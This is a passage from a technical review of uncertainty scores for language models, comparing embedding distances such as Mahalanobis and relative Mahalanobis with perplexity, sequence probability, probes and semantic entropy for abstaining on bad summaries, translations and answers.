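The sum beats perplexity on six of the ten sets. It is clearly worse on the Koran and software texts, where a larger distance goes with slightly *better* translations. Plain MD is not a substitute for RMD here, since input MD had a τ of 0.007 on the pooled translations.

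Combining distance with perplexity also improves abstention. The area under the quality-versus-abstention curve for summaries (higher is better) was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for output RMD and 0.478 for their sum. For translations, it was 0.627 for perplexity, 0.623 for input RMD and 0.647 for their sum. Perplexity performed better than distance on translations at low abstention rates, but worse at high ones.

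### Why does a sum with no tuning do as well as a regression?

The exact weights matter little when two signals are about equally informative. Suppose that, after rescaling both signals to the same spread, their correlations with quality are $c_1$ and $c_2$ and their correlation with each other is $r$. A sum with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ then has a correlation with quality of

$$\frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2r}}.$$

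With $c_1 = 0.30$, $c_2 = 0.40$ and $r = 0.3$, the best weights favour the stronger signal by about 1.7 to 1 and give a correlation of 0.442, compared with 0.434 for equal weights. The regression can therefore gain almost nothing by finding the best weights, and it has to estimate them from noisy data. ROUGE-1 is also a poor regression target for summaries. It falls by about half between BBC and CNN/DailyMail articles (from 0.474 to 0.226), largely because the reference summaries differ in style, while the average human rating only falls from 3.5 to 3.1.

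Equal weights do worse when the signals are unequal or when one is counted twice. Adding both input and output RMD to perplexity gives distance two thirds of the weight. This lowered the pooled τ from 0.415 to 0.401 for summaries and from 0.361 to 0.311 for translations.

The formula also suggests why CNN/DailyMail gains so much. Kendall's τ isn't an ordinary correlation, but if we treat it as one, components that score 0.186 and 0.177 can produce a sum that scores 0.350 only if $r$ is about −0.5. The summaries the model wrote most confidently would then tend to be the farthest from normal summaries, as the copyright notices are.

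The sum may do well on BBC articles partly because of how the ranks were computed. Ren and colleagues apparently ranked each summary within the pooled test set. Output RMD separates BBC articles from the rest so well that nearly all of them would be in roughly the lowest third of the distance ranks, while their perplexity ranks would spread much more widely. Adding distance would then move whole datasets up or down without changing the order of BBC articles very much. If a deployed system ranked against stored BBC articles instead, their distance percentiles would run from 0 to 100, so adding distance would change their order more.

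### How much of the gain comes from telling datasets apart?

With only 100 rated summaries per dataset, τ typically varies by about 0.07 by chance, so most of the differences within single datasets are uncertain. The ratings are also noisy, since the three raters' scores for the same summary had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale.

The pooled results use more data but are harder to interpret. About 75% of the 79,800 pairs among the 400 summaries compare summaries from different datasets. Average ratings were 3.5 for BBC, 3.1 for CNN/DailyMail, 2.3 for Reddit and 1.9 for SAMSum, so a score can do well on these pairs just by separating the datasets. If the summary from the higher-rated dataset had the higher rating in 70% of cross-dataset pairs, a score that ranked summaries by their dataset's average rating, and at random within each dataset, would have a pooled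 τ of about $0.75 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.30$, the same as perplexity.

Input RMD is close to being such a score. It has almost no correlation with quality within three of the four datasets, yet its pooled τ of 0.336 is higher than perplexity's.

Pooling matters even more for translation, where combining ten sets of 1,000 sentences means that about 90% of pairs contain sentences from different datasets. COMET beats the sum of perplexity and input RMD on eight of the ten sets, but does worse than the sum when the sets are pooled. An operator who translates only Reddit comments would do better with COMET, if they have the resources to run it. On software manuals, perplexity by itself beats both.

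Recognising the source is still useful if the system receives such a mixture in practice. As the abstention rate rises, the sum removes the Reddit stories and SAMSum conversations first, and keeps nearly all BBC and CNN/DailyMail articles until it has rejected about 30% of the total. But an operator who knows where each text came from could do much of this with a list of permitted sources. A hybrid's gain within a single source is better evidence for it, and that gain is large only on CNN/DailyMail.

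A score that recognizes sources better can still be worse at predicting summary quality. Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to distinguish training embeddings from background ones. On output embeddings, it detected CNN/DailyMail better than RMD did (AUROC 0.989 against 0.958), but its scores correlated less with human ratings (pooled τ of 0.213 against 0.385). It gave similar scores to news articles close to the training data and conversations far from it, although the model summarizes the news much better.

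### Is one Gaussian enough?

In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object that a single Gaussian fits a text generator's training data badly. A classifier can have one Gaussian centre per class, but a translation model's training sentences form several clusters with no labels to separate them. For example, if the embeddings lie along a line in two equally large clusters, at −10 and +10, each with a variance of 1, a single Gaussian fitted to both has its centre at 0 and a variance of 101. A text at 0, where there are no training data, gets a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0. A text in the middle of either cluster gets 0.99, so it looks less familiar than the text at 0.

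RMD doesn't necessarily fix this. If the background is a Gaussian centred at 0 with a variance of 400, the empty middle has an RMD of 0 and the cluster centre has an RMD of 0.74.

Darrin and colleagues use the model's output probabilities instead of its embeddings. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One version of their score measures how far each of these distributions is from uniform and averages the results over the steps. Another averages the distributions over the output, then finds the most similar average in a reference set of in-domain texts. Because this version compares each text with its nearest neighbour rather than a single centre, the reference texts can form any number of clusters.

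They tested translators from Spanish, German and Dutch into English. Some shifted inputs were in the right language but from another domain, such as medicine or parliamentary debates. Others were in a different language, such as Catalan for a Spanish translator. Each threshold removed about 20% of in-domain inputs, and BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100:

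| Filter | Domain shift: shifted inputs removed | Domain shift: BLEU of the rest | Language shift: shifted inputs removed | Language shift: BLEU of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.2 | 0% | 50.1 |
| MD of the input | 63% | 45.4 | 60% | 55.3 |
| Likelihood | 24% | 50.9 | 65% | 59.7 |
| Distance from uniform (Fisher–Rao) | 23% | 50.0 | 69% | 59.7 |
| Nearest reference distribution (Rényi) | 63% | 46.3 | 57% | 55.6 |

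Under domain shift, MD removed most of the shifted inputs without improving the remaining translations, mainly because translations of the shifted inputs were hardly worse to begin with (43.3 BLEU against 46.9 in-domain). The nearest-reference score had the same problem, so a better fit to several clusters doesn't solve it. Plain likelihood removed far fewer shifted inputs and improved translation quality the most, although its translation model got extra fine-tuning. These tests used plain MD, which was also nearly useless for translation quality in the experiments of Ren and colleagues, so they are weaker evidence about RMD. They also didn't include a hybrid.

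Averaging over tokens is another possible weak point. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token texts. In-domain texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while shifted texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Their method learns a set of query vectors and gives more weight to the tokens that match each query. With one query per dimension and the weighting turned off, it reduces to ordinary MD.

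Hofmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with PEGASUS and BBC articles. Perplexity again failed on CNN/DailyMail, with an AUROC of 0.417. But output MD reached only 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the 2022 paper, perhaps because Ren and colleagues fitted the output Gaussian to human-written reference summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues appear to have used generated ones. Hofmann and colleagues' method reached 0.935 on outputs and 0.975 on inputs. It did much worse on translation, where a threshold that kept 95% of in-domain inputs still let through about 70% of shifted ones. They measured only shift detection, so it isn't clear whether the better distance would make a better hybrid.

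Simple alternatives to averaging don't seem to help. When Vazhentsev and colleagues took the maximum over tokens instead of the average in an English–Russian translator, the AUROC for detecting transcribed audiobooks fell from 0.86 to 0.63.

A system can also build distance into its probabilities during training instead of adding it afterwards. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues did this for T5, another encoder-decoder, in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization* (2023). They replaced its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which is sensitive to distance from the training set. This change alone raised average ROUGE-1 only from 36.05 to 36.21 and made calibration slightly worse. Abstention improved more clearly when they also averaged over several runs of the model, but the extra runs make the system much slower.

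### Distances between attention patterns

Some of the worst translations are *hallucinations*, fluent text with little or no connection to the source sentence. For each word it writes, a translation model's decoder gives the source words attention weights that sum to one. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) introduced distances between patterns of these weights, based on how much weight would have to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into another. *Wass-to-Unif* is the distance from a translation's pattern to an even spread, and *Wass-to-Data* is the distance to the patterns of good translations.

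Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, found that Wass-to-Unif was better than Wass-to-Data at detecting translations completely detached from the source, with an AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.801. For translations that repeat themselves, Wass-to-Data was better, with 0.790 compared with 0.568.

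In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) summed three scores: one built from these attention distances, the model's length-normalised log-probability, and ALTI+, which measures how much the source contributed to the translation. They first rescaled each score using its minimum and maximum on a reference set, and did not tune any weights. On 3,415 German–English translations, the sum had an AUROC of 0.891, against 0.870 for the best single score. On a set with ten translation directions, it had 0.899, against 0.867 for log-probability, although the attention score alone reached 0.648. Taking the largest of the three rescaled scores instead of their sum gave 0.838 on the first set and 0.677 on the second.

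This is good evidence that an untuned sum can improve on likelihood, but the gain may come as much from ALTI+ as from distance. The gain also depends on the metric. At a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations in the ten-direction set, the sum wrongly flagged 30.4% of the other translations, slightly more than log-probability alone (28.9%).

Attention distances transfer poorly to summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues used them to detect unfaithful summaries of CNN/DailyMail and BBC articles, and got a balanced accuracy of about 57%, where guessing gives 50%. A summarizer can attend to the right words and still misstate their meaning. Embedding distances also transfer poorly to newer models. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024), MD and RMD were nearly useless for choosing which of Mistral 7B's summaries and translations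 to withhold, although Ren and colleagues had expected their method to work for models without a separate encoder.

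## Do distance hybrids work for large language models?

Ren and colleagues knew which BBC articles their summarizer was trained on, so they could measure how far a new article lay from them. Most operators of a large language model can't do this, because its pretraining text is enormous and usually private. Having the text might not help much anyway. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that a model can do badly on tasks that its pretraining data cover. For example, a model may get an arithmetic question wrong even when the question closely resembles its pretraining data.

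### What should the reference set contain?

Vazhentsev and colleagues measure distance from the model's own good answers. They run the model on up to 5,000 prompts from a task, score each answer for quality, and keep the hidden-state vectors of the answers that pass a threshold. For maths problems and short questions, they keep only fully correct answers. For summaries and most long answers, they keep those with an AlignScore above 0.3. (AlignScore is a trained model that estimates how well one text supports another.)

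Compared with keeping every answer, this selection raised the normalised area (0 for random rejection, 1 for perfect rejection) by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On MedQUAD, a threshold of 0.3 worked better than 0.1, which lets in wrong answers, or 0.8, which throws out good ones.

Other methods compare a model's answers to the same question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes EigenScore, which samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states spread. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a smaller predictor to estimate the density of such answers in one pass, without sampling them each time. Neither needs a fixed reference corpus, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time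 will look certain under both methods.

Most of these methods don't work with closed models because the providers don't expose hidden states. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), an API may return only the log-probabilities of about 15 candidates per token. An operator could embed the answers with a separate open model, but the distance would then be based on the text rather than on the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

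### A distance for every token

The method of Vazhentsev and colleagues turns distances into one score as follows:

1. Split the labelled prompts into two parts.
2. In the first part, take every token of the good answers and compute the centre $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$ of their hidden-state vectors at each layer $l$.
3. For each answer in the second part, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) of every token at every layer, and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
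4. Compress these numbers to ten with principal component analysis, because the distances at different layers are highly correlated.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the negative of answer quality from the ten numbers.
6. Recompute the centres and covariances from the good answers in both parts.

In the relative version (RMD), the background consists of tokens the model generates for prompts from another corpus.

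Earlier methods averaged the token vectors first and then computed one distance. The order makes a difference. If $\bar h$ is the average of an answer's $T$ token vectors $h_t$ at some layer, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\mu) = (\bar h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h-\mu) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\bar h)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\bar h).$$

When both use the same centre and covariance, the token-level score equals the distance of the average plus a term for how much the tokens vary within the answer. For example, in one dimension with a centre of 0 and a variance of 1, an answer with tokens at −3 and 3 has an average of 0, so the distance of the average is 0, while the token-level score is 9.

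The token-level score also detects the shift in the two-token example that Hofmann and colleagues used to argue against averaging. In that example, the familiar tokens lie along one diagonal, so their variance across it is small, and the shifted tokens on the other diagonal get a very large Mahalanobis distance.

Using a vector for each token, rather than one average per answer, also provides far more data for estimating the covariance. The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so 2,000 averaged answers are too few. At 100 tokens each, the same answers supply 200,000 vectors, although vectors from one answer are related.

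This may partly explain why distances from averaged vectors did so badly in the experiments. On most datasets they were no better than random rejection, whichever layer they came from. The token-level distance beat them on every dataset except SAMSum, where they all performed about equally. It usually worked best in the middle layers.

### How much does sequence probability add?

Vazhentsev and colleagues add the probability of the whole answer in two ways. One is to give it to the regression as an eleventh input. The other is HUQ, which combines its rank with the rank of the regression's output. (The printed formula gives the regression the raw probability, but 100 tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of about $2\times10^{-10}$. An implementation should use the logarithm.)

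They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, open models from Meta and Google, on eleven datasets. The table shows the normalised area for Llama. Quality is measured by accuracy on GSM8k and MMLU and by AlignScore on the rest. SAR samples five answers and weights tokens and answers by how much they matter to the meaning. SAPLMA is a probe that reads one layer's hidden states. The regression uses relative distances.

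| Dataset | Sequence probability | SAR (sampling) | SAPLMA (probe) | Distance regression | Regression with probability | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC summaries) | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
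| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| GSM8k (maths problems) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
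| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Adding sequence probability to the regression raises its average score by 0.09 with Llama and by 0.10 with Gemma, from 0.37 to 0.47. Sequence probability alone averages 0.29 with Gemma. These gains are much clearer than most of those from rank fusion in text classification, although the study reports no error bars. The gains also vary by dataset. With Llama, the combined regression beats both of its components on six of the eleven datasets. The gain on MMLU is very large, but on CNN/DailyMail the combination does worse than sequence probability alone.

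Combining distance with sequence probability in a regression can also do worse than using either alone. When Vazhentsev and colleagues used plain MD instead of relative MD, the distance regression scored 0.39 on SciQ with Llama and sequence probability scored 0.58, but the two together scored 0.18. A regression minimises the error in predicted quality, which doesn't guarantee that it ranks answers well.

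Sequence probability, unlike perplexity, doesn't adjust for answer length, which complicates any comparison with it. On MedQUAD with Gemma, with quality measured by ROUGE-L (overlap with the reference answer), sequence probability scored −0.39 and perplexity scored 0.76. The hybrid regression, which combines distance with sequence probability, scored 0.71, so perplexity alone beat it on this measure without any training. HUQ scored 0.56, lower than the 0.61 of the regression on distance alone. HUQ can only treat low probability as a bad sign, whereas a regression can treat it as a good sign if the training data support that.

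### Is a regression on correctness still a density method?

Unlike the distance score for BBC articles, which needed no judgements of summary quality, this method uses quality judgements twice, to choose the reference answers and to fit the regression. The fitted weights can be negative, so a larger distance at some layer can make an answer look safer. A high score therefore means that the answer's pattern of distances resembles that of bad answers, not necessarily that the answer is unfamiliar.

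I'd call the method a supervised probe with distances as its inputs. It resembles Heng and Soh's approach, which compares the density of correctly handled inputs with that of errors, but it fits a density only to the good answers.

The distances still help by limiting what the regression can learn. SAPLMA takes in thousands of hidden-state values and can easily learn patterns peculiar to its training set, while the distance regression has only ten inputs, or eleven with sequence probability. On most datasets, the regression performed nearly as well with 200 to 500 labelled examples as with 2,000 to 5,000.

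The comparison with SAPLMA is unfair in one respect, because SAPLMA doesn't get sequence probability as an input. Without that input, the distance regression scores 0.35 against SAPLMA's 0.31 with Llama, and both score 0.37 with Gemma. Much of the hybrid's lead over SAPLMA may therefore come from sequence probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test SAPLMA with sequence probability added.

### Does it transfer to unseen datasets?

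An operator rarely has labelled answers for every kind of question that users ask. To test this, Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested on the one they had left out. These are the results for Llama:

| Left-out dataset | Sequence probability | SAPLMA (probe) | Regression with probability | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
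| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | −0.10 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The probe is nearly useless on unfamiliar tasks. The regression loses much of its advantage and does worse than sequence probability on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. HUQ performs best, but it clearly beats sequence probability only on SciQ and MMLU and scores almost the same on the other three datasets.

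HUQ probably transfers better because its ranking by sequence probability needs no training. If the distances are misleading, they can change that ranking only as much as the fusion weight allows. Strangely, however, HUQ did better on MMLU without MMLU training data (0.77) than with it (0.61). Its search must have failed to find good settings in at least one of the two cases.

### Distances and hallucinations

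*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* provides the least favourable evidence. It compared 46 scores on four datasets and three open models. Some datasets test whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document, and others test whether the model makes up facts or answers questions about nonexistent things as if they were real. MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in ten of the twelve dataset-model pairs, and Robust Density Estimation (RDE) was among them in seven.

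The study suggests that a made-up answer needn't look unusual, because it comes from the same model as the good ones. A fluent false biography may have much the same hidden states as a fluent true one. That seems right, but the test also put distance scores at a disadvantage. It averaged the token vectors before computing the distance, a method that had already failed in the 2025 experiments. It also fitted each distribution to 1,000 training examples, while the models' hidden states have at least 4,096 dimensions. These results are good evidence against the older distances, but much weaker evidence against token-level ones.

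A separate test on Mistral 7B suggests that token-level distances can help detect made-up facts. Vazhentsev and colleagues broke long answers into claims and tried to find the false ones by combining distance with claim-conditioned probability (CCP), a confidence score that ignores alternative tokens that would leave the meaning unchanged. CCP alone had an AUROC of 0.716 and the distance regression alone had 0.647, while combining the two with HUQ gave 0.750. Distance improved on a strong confidence score here, since CCP was also one of the two most dependable scores in the comparison of 46.

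The other was CocoaMSP, which multiplies the uncertainty from sequence probability by the average difference in meaning between sampled answers. An improbable answer gets a low uncertainty score if the samples agree with it, since the model may have chosen an unusual wording. This method needs several samples for each question, but no reference set.

Answer length is a strong baseline here too. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the statements that a source document didn't support, Llama-2 13B made unsupported statements in 27% of its shortest answers and 85% of its longest. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best uncertainty score. A hybrid that can't beat a token count isn't worth deploying, so an operator should include a token count in the comparison.

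The best score also changed from task to task. For the same model, the rankings of the scores on different datasets were only weakly correlated (Kendall's τ of about 0.1), so fusion weights tuned on one task are unlikely to suit another.

### Combining a probe with answer consistency

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* drops distance altogether and combines a probe with *semantic entropy*. To compute semantic entropy, the system samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. The probe is a logistic regression that reads the hidden states just before the model starts to answer and predicts whether the answer will be correct. Another logistic regression then combines the two scores. The AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on two of the three datasets were:

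| Model | TriviaQA: entropy | TriviaQA: probe | TriviaQA: both | MedicalQA: entropy | MedicalQA: probe | MedicalQA: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

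The combination helps Qwen and Gemma and hurts Llama and Ministral. Across all three datasets, it beats both components in five of twelve cases and does worse than semantic entropy in the other seven. Each test set has only 150 questions, so most of these differences are within the noise, but the drop from 0.772 to 0.628 isn't small.

The Qwen results show why a second signal can help. Many of the model's answers to trivia questions had a semantic entropy of zero because all ten samples agreed, but a good number of those answers were wrong. Semantic entropy can't rank these answers, whereas the probe gave many of the wrong ones a higher risk.

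The losses probably occurred because the researchers fitted the combination on the same 700 questions they had used to train the probe. A probe with thousands of inputs looks much more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so the combination gives it too much weight. The researchers acknowledge a mild bias of this kind and rely on regularisation to limit it. For Ministral on MedicalQA, the combined score ended up much closer to the weak probe than to semantic entropy, which suggests that regularisation wasn't enough. Vazhentsev and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the distances and the regression on different examples.

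The same study also paired the probe with the average log-probability per token, which needs no sampling, but this raised the probe's AUROC by only 0.004 on average. This is the closest result to the missing test of SAPLMA with sequence probability, and it suggests that a confidence score doesn't always add much to a probe. However, the answers in this study are short, and the combination has the same training problem.

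Later work feeds more signals to a single classifier. *CrossHallu* (2026) joins features of the hidden states, attention and token probabilities into one vector. The distances it uses are between neighbouring layers of the model for the same token, not between an answer and reference data.

### When is sequence probability a good guide?

The confidence half of a hybrid also has weaknesses. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (June 2026) measured how sequence probability relates to correctness for small Qwen and OLMo models on six benchmarks, using eight ways of choosing tokens.

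With the model, dataset and decoding method fixed, the model was usually more accurate on questions where it gave more probable answers. The relationship was strongest on competition maths. Models trained further after pretraining mostly showed it on every benchmark, while models with only pretraining often had a strong negative correlation on a test of following formatting instructions. The overall result is encouraging for hybrids, which also compare the probabilities of answers to different questions.

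The relationship between sequence probability and accuracy was unreliable in the other comparisons. Changing a decoding setting nearly always made the answers more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Among 32 answers to the same question, the more probable ones were no more likely to be right, except on competition maths. So although sequence probability works for deciding which questions to refuse, that doesn't justify using it to pick the best of several answers.

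The correlation within a dataset was also higher where the model was more accurate. Across models and tasks, its correlation with accuracy was 0.66 for raw pretrained models and 0.59 for the others. Confidence may therefore deserve less weight on the tasks where the model makes the most errors, which are also where abstention matters most.

Decoding settings matter for rank fusion in another way. The *temperature* sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling, and Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) point out in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that changing it in effect means using a different language model. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.94 and 0.06. An answer in which every token is the more likely of two such options has a perplexity of 1.25 at the original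 temperature and 1.06 at the lower one. If the system compared the new value with reference answers from the original temperature, nearly every answer could look unusually confident. The reference answers and the new ones need the same settings, or the system should always compute probabilities at one fixed temperature.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A language model can also state its confidence as a number. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write biographies and split them into single claims. For each claim, the model then gave a short reason for its judgement and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Their system replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, such as a year in place of an exact date, so coverage here means the share of information that remains.

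They compared the stated confidence with the best of several scores based on log-probabilities, and with *P(True)*, the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a claim is true:

| Confidence score | AURC (lower is better) | AUROC for separating true and false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.443 | 0.74 |
| Average log-probability | 0.523 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.694 | 0.35 |

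Stated confidence clearly performs better, but the comparison favours it. The model reasons about each claim before rating it, which requires generating extra text. Goren and colleagues also computed the log-probabilities by feeding the rewritten claims back into the model instead of taking them from the original biography, so they partly reflect how natural each rewritten sentence sounds. The original token probabilities might have performed better.

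Unlike distance and log-probabilities, stated confidence needs only the model's text output, so Goren and colleagues could also use it with GPT-5.2, a closed model whose hidden states are unavailable for a distance score.

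## Which signal wins when the test set mixes shifted inputs and in-domain errors?

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 comments and its moderators can read 200 of them. The classifier gets 10% of in-domain comments and 60% of shifted comments wrong. Rejecting the 200 comments with the highest softmax uncertainty catches 60% of the in-domain errors and 30% of the errors on shifted comments. Rejecting the 200 most distant comments catches 20% of the in-domain errors and 80% of the errors on shifted comments.

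If the shifted share $s$ is 5%, the classifier makes 95 in-domain errors and 30 shifted ones. Softmax catches 57 + 9 = 66, and distance catches 19 + 24 = 43. If $s$ is 20%, the classifier makes 80 in-domain errors and 120 shifted ones. Softmax catches 48 + 36 = 84, and distance catches 16 + 96 = 112.

The lead changes where softmax's advantage on in-domain errors equals distance's advantage on shifted ones. Let $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{shift}}$ be the two error rates, $a$ the gap between the catch rates on in-domain errors (0.6 − 0.2) and $b$ the gap on shifted errors (0.8 − 0.3). Then

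$$s^* = \frac{a\,e_{\text{in}}}{a\,e_{\text{in}} + b\,e_{\text{shift}}} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.10}{0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 12\%.$$

The crossover depends heavily on the classifier's error rate under shift. If it got only 20% of shifted comments wrong, distance would not outperform confidence until $s$ reached about 29%.

Holding the catch rates fixed is a simplification. The moderators can review only 200 comments however many shifted ones arrive, so catching 80% of the shifted errors by distance gets harder as $s$ grows. Above $s = 39\%$ it is impossible, because 80% of the shifted errors is more than 200 comments.

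### Does the lead change in real data?

For image classifiers, the best score depends on the mix of shifted inputs and in-domain errors. Xia and Bouganis varied the share of shifted images in the test set and, separately, the penalty for accepting a shifted image relative to an in-domain error. Softmax was the best score when in-domain errors made up most of the risk. As shifted images became more common or carried a larger penalty, other scores matched softmax and some outperformed it.

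The reported AUROCs determine the share of shifted images at which each score overtakes softmax. The AUROC for separating correct predictions from everything the system should reject is an average of the AUROCs for in-domain errors and for shifted images, weighted by the number of each. The classifier got 19% of in-domain images wrong. When the shifted images are photographs of textures, the energy score overtakes softmax once they make up about 39% of the test set. ViM, which adds the energy score to the residual score, overtakes softmax at about 25%. SIRC does so at only about 1%, because it is only very slightly worse than softmax on in-domain errors. With the plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, the energy score never overtakes softmax, because it is also slightly worse at separating those images from correct predictions.

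Increasing the harm of a shifted error relative to an in-domain one has much the same effect as increasing the shifted share. In the comment example at $s = 5\%$, suppose a shifted error does three times as much harm as an in-domain one. Softmax then prevents 57 + 27 = 84 units of harm and distance prevents 19 + 72 = 91, so distance wins even though it catches far fewer errors. An operator can choose the harm ratio, but Xia and Bouganis point out that the operator can't control the shifted share and usually knows almost nothing about it.

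In translation, the better signal can also change with the abstention rate, even when the mixture of inputs stays the same. When Ren and colleagues pooled ten translation test sets, nine of them shifted, perplexity gave better average quality than distance at abstention rates below 65%, and distance gave better quality above that. A service that could withhold only a fifth of its translations would therefore have done better with perplexity, even though 90% of its inputs were shifted.

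Perplexity does better than distance at low abstention rates, perhaps because the system has to find the worst individual translations, and distance is a poor guide to which translations are bad within a dataset. At high rates, the result depends more on which datasets are left, and distance keeps the legal and in-domain texts, which the model translates best. This explanation seems more likely than Ren and colleagues' suggestion that distance is better at rejecting the farther texts and perplexity at rejecting the nearer ones. Distance removes the farthest texts first, so their suggestion would predict that it does better at low rates, where it actually does worse.

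For summaries, distance beat perplexity at almost every abstention rate, since it could find many of the bad ones just by recognising the source.

### What happens when every input is shifted?

A distance score can catch errors by telling shifted inputs from in-domain ones, or by ranking errors above correct predictions within each group. Suppose a score does only the first. It puts every shifted comment ahead of every in-domain one and orders each group at random. With the same error rates and 200 rejections as before, it catches this many errors:

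| Shifted share | Total errors | Caught by random rejection | Caught by the shift detector | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 125 | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 50% | 350 | 70 | 120 | 50 |
| 100% | 600 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The detector separates shifted comments from in-domain ones perfectly, but it is useless at both ends of the table, where the comments are all in-domain or all shifted. A large shifted share therefore helps distance only if some in-domain inputs remain, or if distance also ranks errors within the shifted group.

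The makeup of the test sets explains an apparent conflict between two of the main studies of hybrids. Ren and colleagues found that adding distance to perplexity helps most when shifted data join the in-domain data, in tests that mixed several datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that the gains from HUQ, their rank-based hybrid, fade as the test data move away from the training data. Each of their test sets comes from a single source, so if one is shifted, most of its inputs have probably shifted together. Ren and colleagues also found uneven gains from adding distance within single shifted datasets.

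Khallaf and Sharoff tested the case where every input is shifted. They trained their sentence-difficulty classifier on one collection of sentences and applied it to others. Four of the test sets contrast Wikipedia with Vikidia, an encyclopedia written for children, and the fifth contrasts Spanish news with a simplified version. Catalan and Spanish were also absent from the training data. The average macro F1 fell from 0.83 in-domain to 0.68 on the Wikipedia sets. This is how many percentage points it changed when the system rejected its most uncertain 5% or 15% of sentences:

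| Test set | Softmax, 5% | MD, 5% | Hybrid, 5% | Softmax, 15% | MD, 15% | Hybrid, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, Wikipedia | −0.90 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.13 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| English, Wikipedia | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 2.56 | 1.05 | 1.86 |
| French, Wikipedia | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
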